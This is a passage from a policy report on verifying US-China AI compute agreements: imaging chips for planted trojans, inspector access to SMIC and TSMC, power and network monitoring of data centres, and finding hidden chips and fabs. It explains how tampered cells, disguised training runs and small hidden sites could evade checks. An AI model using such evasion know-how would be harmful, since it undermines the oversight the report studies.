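Sampling therefore works well against a cheat who needs thousands of altered chips for a training run, but badly against one who needs only a single chip, for example to extract a secret model that is supposed to run only on approved hardware. To have a 95% chance of picking a single altered chip out of 400,000, inspectors would have to test 380,000.

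Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000, and imaging only some of those. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones, and a 95% chance if the batch were 3,000.

The formula holds only if inspectors choose at random from all the chips, the factory cannot predict or replace their choices, and the test catches every bad chip. If the test catches each bad chip only half the time, *p* becomes *p*/2, and inspectors need to test 598 chips instead of 299 to find a bad one when 1% are bad.

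Even that correction may be too optimistic, because imaging errors are not independent. If SMIC changed a mask, every die printed with it would contain the same alteration. Imaging 10,000 of those dies would be no more likely to reveal the change than imaging one, because detection depends on whether the microscope can see it. A large sample is most useful for detecting differences between chips, such as a second set of masks or a copied key.

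### Finding altered circuits with a microscope

The best evidence on imaging is an experiment in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023). It used four real chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A red team altered each chip's design files in ten places, so the files no longer matched the silicon. A blue team then had to find the differences, as an inspector would if a factory had departed from the approved design.

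The changes were to standard cells, the blocks of a few transistors from which engineers build digital circuits. In each chip, four changes made it look as if the factory had replaced filler with a working cell, and the other six as if it had replaced one working cell with another.

Puschner and colleagues' blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the cells were visible, then photographed them with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the design file and compared each cell with others of the same type. The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

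| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The false alarms were few enough for a person to check by eye, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED that a better microscope might have found the three missed changes but would cost millions. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says that a clean room and machine learning could also help.

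The experiment covered about one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip, while an Ascend 910C die measures 665 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would take nearly three years to photograph a whole die, and at the same error rate the software would raise about 250,000 false alarms. Finer circuits would need sharper pictures and probably more time. Using several microscopes would be faster, but inspectors would be more likely to concentrate on the security circuit and its connections.

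Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the original design was trustworthy and that any tampering happened later. American inspectors could not assume that about a Huawei design. If the approved file already contained a hidden function, a chip with that function would match the file. Inspectors would therefore need the design review in the first step as well as the microscope.

### Finer circuits and stacked dies

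Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the first study's pictures with better software that uses the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. They found every planted change at all four sizes, including those the first study missed, and reduced the false alarms on three of the chips.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that some pairs of cells do opposite things but look the same in the images. These pairs were most common at 28 nanometres. In a simulated design, swapping a few such cells disabled a processor's access controls. More sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs, but the team expects it to be costly and difficult across a whole die.

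A joint specification could avoid much of this problem by banning look-alike cells from the security circuit. Dorschel and colleagues say the ban would add little to a chip's size and hardly affect its performance. It would not stop a factory from changing the chemical treatment of the silicon while leaving the shapes intact, a change their study did not cover.

Machine learning has not yet solved this problem either. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) detected altered shapes with over 91% accuracy, but their images covered a square 156 micrometres wide, about 0.2% of a small microprocessor. The cells on that chip were 700 to 800 nanometres wide, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on chips made with SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process.

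X-rays can resolve the circuits in an advanced chip. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas et al., 2024) reports a three-dimensional image of part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The X-rays leave the sample intact, but researchers first have to cut it out of the chip. According to *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso), the scan took 40 hours, and a stronger beam could in theory reduce that to one hour.

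The X-ray method is too slow to scan a complete Ascend chip. It captures 14,000 resolution elements a second, or about two billion in 40 hours. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, two billion of them fill a block about 5 micrometres across. Covering one square millimetre would take about 40,000 blocks, or more than four years of continuous scanning even if each block took one hour instead of 40. Inspectors could still use X-rays to examine a suspicious spot or a few random patches.

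Laboratory X-ray machines are more practical but much less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that the chip industry has no great options for quick, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres, and presents a system that can image features of 160 nanometres. Levine, Alpert and colleagues imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip without cutting it out, as described in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2023). Inspectors could use such machines to look for an extra die or unexpected wiring inside a package, but not to check an Ascend's transistors.

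Stacking dies also makes inspection harder. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes scanning a flat 16-nanometre chip with X-rays that entered at an angle. Even the most detailed scan left some ambiguity about features at different depths. This would be a problem for the Ascend 990, which will have stacked logic dies and will probably be the first chip to carry the new circuits. Inspectors would do better to take samples before the factory joins the dies.

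No one has published an experiment in which one team plants changes in a 7-nanometre chip and a separate team tries to find them. Until someone does, both governments would have more reason to trust a separate security module made with an older process. Puschner and colleagues found every planted change in chips made at 65 and 40 nanometres, and a module that only counts and reports does not need the latest transistors. Inspectors would still have to check that the Ascend could not work around the module.

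### Getting inspectors into SMIC

SMIC would have good reasons to refuse inspections. Its yields, machine settings and cell designs are trade secrets, and an inspector who checked the material balance would learn its yields. An inspector could also see which foreign machines SMIC uses and perhaps where it gets spare parts. The United States could use that information to tighten export controls. AEI urges the United States and its allies to restrict China's ability to buy and upgrade older lithography machines.

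Managed access, an arms-control practice, could protect some of these secrets. It lets the host cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still check what the agreement requires. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites treaty inspections that were limited in number and focused on counting specific hardware, and the tamper-evident seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers.

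At SMIC, sealed cameras could watch the wafer carriers and doors but not the machines' control screens. Both governments could hold part of the key to the recordings and open them only after a discrepancy. For the design review, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country working under strict information security. These arrangements would protect machine settings fairly well. Yields are harder to hide because the inspectors need them for the count.

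Neutral inspectors could keep the yields secret from both governments and report only whether the balance closed. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, recommend neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving ways to share data. Qualified neutral inspectors may be hard to find, because much of the expertise in advanced chipmaking is in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Switzerland could help with imaging, because researchers scanned the 16-nanometre chip at the Swiss Light Source, a public X-ray facility.

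American sanctions are a legal obstacle that Washington can remove. Because SMIC is on the Entity List, even the inspectors' cameras and testers could need an export licence. US rules also restrict how American citizens may support advanced chip production in China. The US government could license the inspections and their equipment without allowing other sales. Congress might object that inspectors were helping SMIC find manufacturing faults, so the agreement would need to bar inspectors from giving technical advice.

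### Reciprocal access to TSMC

Beijing would expect the same access to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. It would have a strong case, because the same percentage error in counting could hide far more American computing power than Chinese. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100e, so a 1% error could hide 230,000 H100e, compared with 8,800 for Huawei's chips.

The US government could admit inspectors to TSMC's fabs in Arizona, but TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Washington cannot promise access there without the consent of Taiwan's government, which would probably see Chinese officials in TSMC's fabs as a security threat. TSMC would also worry about its process secrets, since SMIC is trying to catch up.

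Neutral inspectors are therefore even more important at TSMC than at SMIC. The two governments could begin with a trial at one SMIC site and TSMC's Arizona site, which would test the procedures without involving Taiwan. China could also choose finished Nvidia chips at random from American data centres and have a neutral laboratory take them apart to check the security circuit. That would replace some of the checks inside TSMC's fabs, but it would not reveal how many chips TSMC had made.

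The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot monitor. If Taiwan refused to admit inspectors, this rule could stop most of Nvidia's supply. The United States is unlikely to accept that risk unless it has first agreed on access with Taiwan.

### Published views on feasibility

Published assessments rate fab inspections as more feasible than verifying what is in the chips. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible in less than a year. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) are more cautious in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They give fab inspections a medium rating, which means the inspections need significant work before real use, and give a low rating to verifying that new chips carry governance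 features as specified. A low rating means that a method lacks even a working prototype or that important parts of it remain undefined.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which only three include fab inspections and six include some form of production tracking. They consider tracking every new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre technically sufficient today, with a halt to production as the last resort. But they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the main obstacles at SMIC and TSMC. Their argument also relies on TSMC's dominance in logic dies and advanced packaging, so inspectors would need a separate system for the Chinese factories that make Ascend chips. None of these checks would reveal undeclared factories or chip stocks.

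Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique protects chips well enough, and they recommend the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. For an Ascend, that would mean examining the security circuit and the key-writing station most closely and relying on counts and random functional tests for the rest of the chip.

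## Covering chips already made and production that is not declared

Most Ascend chips that Huawei makes before an agreed feature is ready will never have it. If the feature needs new circuits, that will include nearly every chip made before 2030. Verifiers can still check how owners use these chips from outside the chips themselves, if the owners declare them and admit inspectors. Undeclared chips are a harder problem because small groups of them are difficult to find, and the evidence on what China has made, bought and stockpiled leaves an uncertainty of several hundred thousand H100e.

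### Checking declared chips from outside

Off-chip verification uses sensors and records that the verifier can trust without trusting Huawei's circuits or keys. Baker and colleagues think it may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. Relying on built-in security instead could mean replacing millions of chips if their circuits turned out to be flawed.

The simplest method is for inspectors to count the chips in each declared data centre and install sealed cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately. The method works equally well for Ascend and Nvidia chips, but it shows only where the chips are.

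Power readings can show something about what the chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

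The method depends on a reference recording of permitted work on the host's own hardware. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A reference that contained training was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Verifiers would therefore have to control what runs during the recording. They should also test the monitor with known training, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted reference.

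Ascend chips would need their own recordings, probably a new set for each generation. Kimpson also tested only one chip, running a model of 168 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work across thousands of chips running much larger models.

A power meter on the whole building depends less on the make of chip. In synchronous training, all the chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so the building's power use rises and falls with each round. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled such a data centre and concluded that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm, and that hiding it would be expensive. But the meter detects only a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

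Power readings could also help with compute accounting, in which the verifier compares the work an operator declares with the total its chips could have done. At 30% utilisation, DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If verifiers accounted for 95% of that, the remainder would be about 10²⁵ operations, which is well below a limit of 10²⁶ but roughly equal to a limit of 10²⁵. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for 99.5%.

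*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tightly power readings can bound the amount of computation when an operator is trying to evade them. Power readings alone seem unlikely to account for 99.5% of computation, since different jobs do different amounts of arithmetic for the same electricity. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use from a cluster's specifications as an unsolved problem. For Ascend chips, Huawei would have to supply many of those specifications.

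### Network taps and reruns

A network tap, such as the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, gives the verifier only fingerprints of a data centre's traffic, so the host must keep the original data in case the verifier asks to check it. The host must also route every outside connection through the gateway and accept physical monitoring of the building. The make of chip hardly matters because the gateway handles ordinary network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

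Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how verifiers could then test the recorded work. They would pick fingerprints at random, and the host would bring the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre. Computers trusted by different parties would rerun the work there, without the host's secrets leaving the building, and compare the results with the recorded output.

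The rerun has to match the original exactly, because unexplained differences could carry hidden information. An exact match is difficult because chips round intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The host therefore has to disclose the type of chip, the exact model parameters, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together.

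With those details, another make of computer can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya's examples of the software to record come mostly from Nvidia's ecosystem, so verifiers would need equivalent information about Huawei's CANN. Alternatively, they could rerun the work on an untrusted Ascend, giving it only the inputs so that it could not simply copy the expected answer. A small trusted computer would then compare the Ascend's result with that answer.

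| Method | What it can show | What the host must provide | Dependence on the chip's make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and sealed cameras | Declared chips are present and stay in place | Access and a list of chips | None |
| Current probe on each chip | The work resembles the declared work | Access to power cables and a clean reference recording | High |
| Power meter for the building | Many chips are working in a regular cycle | Access to the power supply | Low |
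| Network tap | What data crossed the boundary | A single monitored boundary and stored data | Low at the boundary, high inside a pod |
| Reruns of random samples | A declared job produced the recorded output | Model, data, software details and a secure room | High |

### Huawei's pods

Huawei's largest systems have fewer convenient places for a tap. In Nvidia's current racks, 72 GPUs exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second each, but traffic leaving the rack moves to a separate network at 100 gigabytes a second per GPU, where verifiers could observe or restrict it. In Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the fast network is the company's own interconnect, UnifiedBus, and it ends only at the edge of a pod of 8,192 chips. It joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the pod.

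For inference, Cankaya suggests drawing the monitored boundary around a few hundred accelerators. The heaviest traffic then stays inside the boundary, so the tap handles mainly requests, answers and files. A CloudMatrix 384 is about the right size, but a SuperPoD is more than 20 times as large.

Monitoring inside the SuperPoD would be much harder. Each Ascend 950 can send about one terabyte a second, so the pod's chips could together send 8 petabytes a second. Verifiers could record only random samples of this traffic, using equipment that could decode UnifiedBus. Taps at the pod's outer edge should involve more familiar technology, since Epoch AI notes that Huawei's current systems still use conventional Ethernet for some traffic.

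The pods also conflict with Scher and Thiergart's example of a bandwidth limit, which allows fast links only within groups of 128 chips. Huawei would have to divide each SuperPoD into 64 groups and slow the connections between them. Each group could still run a large model, since 128 Ascend 950DTs have up to 18.4 terabytes of memory and a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. But the limit would remove much of the advantage of connecting thousands of weak chips.

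Beijing would probably object to a rule that broke up Huawei's pods but left Nvidia's 72-GPU racks intact. The same rule may eventually affect Nvidia too, because it plans systems with 576 closely connected GPUs for 2028.

Verifiers could instead treat each pod as one unit and restrict only the links between pods. At 30% utilisation, an Atlas 950 SuperPoD would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips, could do it in about eight months if each of its chips were twice as fast as those in the 950. Pod-sized units would therefore suit a limit of 10²⁶ operations for now, but a limit of 10²⁵ would require checks inside the pod.

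### How quickly the fleet would turn over

If Huawei's output doubled every year, chips with the feature would soon outnumber the rest. Call last year's output O. The year before, it was O/2, and the year before that O/4, so all the chips made so far add up to about 2O. This year's output is also 2O. If every new chip carries the feature, half of all the computing power ever made has it after one year. After *n* years, the share is

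1 − 1/2ⁿ,

or 75% after two years and 87.5% after three.

Huawei's output may not grow that fast once its foreign HBM runs out, since Epoch AI's projection for 2028 on Chinese HBM alone is only slightly above the total for 2026. With constant output O and an older stock S, the share is

nO / (S + nO).

ChinaTalk counted Chinese-designed chips equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s in spring 2026, and this year's production should bring the total close to 2 million. The table assumes that output then stays at the equivalent of one million H100s a year.

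| Time since the feature was introduced | Output doubles yearly | Flat output, feature from 2027 | Flat output, feature from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Two years | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| Three years | 87.5% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Time to reach 87.5% | 3 years | 14 years | 35 years |

The last column uses an older stock of 5 million H100e, because Huawei would make another 3 million without the feature from 2027 to 2029. These figures count every chip ever made, so they overstate the delay if many older chips fail or their owners retire them. Growth in Chinese memory production could also shorten the delay considerably. If Huawei made 12 million H100e in 2030, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic calculation, about 70% of the computing power would have the feature within a year.

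America's stock of chips would probably turn over faster than China's, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to roughly double each year until 2028. Three years after both countries introduced a feature, most American computing power could have it while much of China's still lacked it.

The number of older chips matters more than their share of the total, because new production would reduce that share without reducing what the chips could do. Two million H100e of older chips could support about 50 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days. Inspectors would have to keep checking these chips from outside until their owners retired or dismantled them.

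### Finding undeclared chips

Checks on declared chips are only as useful as their coverage of the total stock, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, divide enforcement into three tasks:

- preventing monitored chips from escaping control
- tracking new chips into monitored data centres
- finding hidden capacity that already exists

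They conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the first check to fail as the regulated amount of computing shrinks. Monitoring a declared chip does not become harder as that amount falls, and inspectors can cut the power to a site if other checks fail. Tracking new chips also remains workable while only a few factories can make them. But smaller hidden sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more such buildings to search.

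Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of 10,000 H100e, which draws about 10 megawatts, stands out because it has large cooling equipment on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 H100e the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. A satellite-image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

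The table compares those sizes with the computing power needed for a 100-day training run at 30% utilisation.

| Operations in the run | H100e needed | Detection if nobody deliberately hides the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 | Likely |
| 10²⁵ | 3,900 | Unreliable |
| 10²⁴ | 390 | Unlikely |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site of 100,000 H100e could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so even the highest limit in the table is not completely safe. However, Koopmanschap and Barten based their estimates on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

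Ownership records provide another way to search. Of the 20.2 million chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners. The public count does not assign the Chinese chips to named companies, but this does not mean that China is hiding them. A declaration could supply the companies' names and the chips' locations, which inspectors could then check.

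*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a much stricter standard. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and any group of chips totalling more than 16 H100e (about 32 Ascend 950s) outside a monitored site. Satellites could not enforce this standard, so the draft relies on supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

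### Hidden factories

An advanced logic fab would be much harder to keep secret than a small data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly today, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. Scher and Thiergart also think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to create. Barnett and colleagues propose monitoring industrial construction to detect new fabs, and using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that closed fabs stay shut.

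Foreign suppliers' sales and service records could also help verifiers account for chipmaking machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates China's government for the US Congress, found that China remains the largest market for this equipment and that servicing after the sale helps Chinese fabs keep restricted machines running. These records are becoming weaker evidence as China makes more of its own equipment. American Affairs, a US policy journal, expects that by 2028 any new Chinese fab will probably be able to use domestic equipment for half its tools. A secret fab would still need foreign equipment for the other half, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

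Verifiers would find it harder to rule out a hidden HBM line. HBM starts with DRAM wafers, which China already makes in large numbers, and most of the equipment for bonding chips together is outside US export controls. Verifiers could watch equipment sales. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Epoch AI calls such figures a noisy signal, and they do not show what each buyer is making. HBM from a hidden line would still be useless for accelerators without logic dies, so counting those dies provides a second check.

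A small discrepancy at a declared fab is a more realistic concern than a secret fab. At a 35% die yield and an 80% assembly rate, making 39,000 H100e of Ascend 950s in a year takes only about 320 wafers a month, roughly 0.5% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues projected for SMIC in 2026. Inspectors would therefore learn more from accurate counts at SMIC than from a wide search for unknown fabs.

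### Checking China's opening declaration

If inspectors could track all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. China's initial declaration would have to cover finished chips as well as unused dies and memory, since Huawei could later turn those parts into chips.

Foreign suppliers' records would help establish how many TSMC dies and foreign HBM stacks went into production, but it is less clear how many working chips came out. If Huawei had used all of its roughly 2.9 million TSMC dies in Ascend 910Cs, it could have assembled 1.45 million packages. If 75% to 85% of those packages worked, it would have between 1.09 million and 1.23 million chips. The difference of 145,000 chips equals 116,000 H100e, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Factory test records and stored scrap could narrow that range, if Huawei kept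 them.

Outside estimates are too imprecise to show whether a declaration is complete. ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese-designed chips spans more than half a million H100e, so a complete declaration and one that left out several hundred thousand H100e could both fall inside it. The range for smuggled chips is about twice as wide, which makes Nvidia chips in China a larger source of uncertainty than Ascends.

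Verifiers can estimate a chip stock more reliably by measuring it in more than one way. ChinaTalk compared the number of chips China could have obtained with the computing power its AI models appear to need. Epoch AI estimates smuggling both from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and from sales inside China, because every smuggled chip must pass through both stages. If a declaration fell well below both estimates, inspectors would have reason to ask for purchase records and visit more sites.

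People who handled the chips could fill some of the remaining gaps. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and neither requires new technology. Baker and colleagues are less certain, because the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible.

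## What China could be offered for building in governance features

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for governance features in Chinese chips. Finished Nvidia chips are a weaker offer, because Beijing has kept most H200s out of the mainland since the United States agreed to sell them to China in December 2025. HBM would let Huawei make more chips, so Washington would have to supply it in small amounts and stop if verification failed.

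### The condition for an agreement

China would gain from an agreement if American restraint, better access to trade and a lower risk of an AI disaster were worth more to it than what it gave up. It would lose some secrecy about its chips and data centres, some freedom to train what it likes, and some protection against a foreign power disabling its machines. It would also have to believe that Washington would keep its side of the bargain. In symbols, China should accept if

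q × (R + T + S) > K + F + D.

China would gain restraint, trade access and safety from a deal only if the United States kept its promises, but it would lose secrecy, flexibility and protection against having its chips disabled either way. If Beijing put the benefits at 10 and the losses at 6, on any scale, it would have to think the United States more than 60% likely to keep its promises for the deal to be worth accepting.

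Each term measures the change from what China would have without an agreement, so a chip that Chinese companies can already smuggle, rent or buy under an ordinary licence adds nothing to T. D stays small if a feature only reports and cannot switch a chip off.

China's losses would also be harder to reverse than its gains. The US can quickly revoke an export licence, but Huawei cannot make a chip design secret again once American engineers have seen it. China therefore has reason to disclose its secrets slowly and to want the benefits early.

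The United States faces the same test, but it would also have to provide the inducement, and it has more computing power to restrain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. An inducement that narrowed the American lead could make Washington less interested in the agreement it was meant to secure.

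Americans disagree about whether to seek such a bargain. McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that limit China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticizes this approach for treating a dialogue about reducing risks like an arms control negotiation.

### The possible inducements

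| Inducement | What China gains | What it costs the United States | Can Washington withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of Nvidia H200s | More training capacity, but competition for Huawei | Stronger Chinese models | Future sales only |
| Rental of Nvidia chips abroad | Use of better chips than it can import | Stronger Chinese models | Yes, almost at once |
| High-bandwidth memory | More and better Ascends | Less memory for American chips, more Chinese production | Future deliveries only |
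| Chipmaking tools | Production capacity for many years | Much of its manufacturing lead | Parts and servicing only |
| Removal from sanctions lists | Easier purchases and better standing | A penalty it could use later | Yes, by relisting |
| Acceptance of Ascend in other countries | Export income, though little at first | Some Nvidia sales later on | Mostly |
| Identical duties on American chips | Information about a much larger fleet | Disclosure by American companies | Yes, but China would probably stop reporting too |

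Inducements that Washington can withdraw easily are safer for Washington, but Beijing will value them less because they lower *q*. Tools would be worth a great deal to Beijing because nobody could take them back, but Washington would lose its leverage as soon as they arrived.

### What happened to the H20 and H200

Washington has tried selling chips to China twice since 2025, and Beijing resisted both times. After the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's slower H20 chip in mid-2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about backdoors and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued that the American hope of keeping China "hooked" on American technology did not fit Beijing's push for self-reliance.

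In December 2025 President Trump offered the H200, a much better chip. Approved Chinese customers could buy it if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts. The detailed terms followed in January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, on several conditions:

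- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales could not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States.

None of the conditions concerned China's own chips. Washington gave up an inducement in exchange for a fee, when it might have asked for a first step on verification instead.

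One reason may be that American officials overestimated Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials concluded Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 430,000, or 1.5 million when all Ascend models are counted. Officials who expected millions of Huawei chips would have seen H200 sales as a way to defend Nvidia's position and would not have expected Beijing to make concessions in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar public reason, saying the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

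Licensing does not seem to have been the main obstacle to H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. About ten Chinese companies had approval, yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the number of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

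Beijing relaxed its own restrictions slightly that month. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), companies could ask to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips while domestic designers caught up.

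ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each had an American licence for up to about 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, still without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the figure to two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce this year.

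On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The sales figure of $2.4 billion looks too low for the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. In late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, or more than $110,000 per chip, about three times the price a year earlier. Even at the earlier price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 60,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost over $20 billion. Other sellers may have supplied many of the chips in Hong Kong, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sales. The stockpile may also be smaller than reported.

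As of December 2026, American rules still allow H200 sales to China, but Nvidia has stopped making the chip and the Chinese government has never approved imports on a large scale.

### Whether finished chips are still worth offering

The H200 episode shows that Beijing will turn down a large number of useful chips to protect its own industry. It is weaker evidence that China has no use for them, since Chinese companies were paying triple the earlier price. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. But the Chinese government, which would sign the agreement, wants Nvidia chips less than these companies do.

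Beijing was willing to admit some H200s for training but wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference, where Ascends are more competitive. An offer limited to training chips would suit that policy better than open sales. It would also direct the chips to training, the most important use to monitor under an agreement.

Letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad may be a better version of the offer. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites practitioners at the Shanghai conference who said that Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips through partners in other countries. Beijing tolerates this, since its own instructions steer Nvidia chips towards companies' overseas operations. The American rule of 19 November requires a licence for much of this rental, so Washington can now offer to restore access.

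A cloud company in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes, and its chips stay where inspectors can visit them. The United States would therefore risk less by licensing the rental of 50,000 chips than by exporting the same number. But Beijing would hesitate to give up secrets for rented chips, because developers who relied on them could lose access halfway through a training run.

Congress may not allow either version. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive of putting national security at risk for profit, as Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The commercial cost of blocking the sales would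 be small, because licensed sales to China made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported in the same quarter.

### Why memory is the stronger offer

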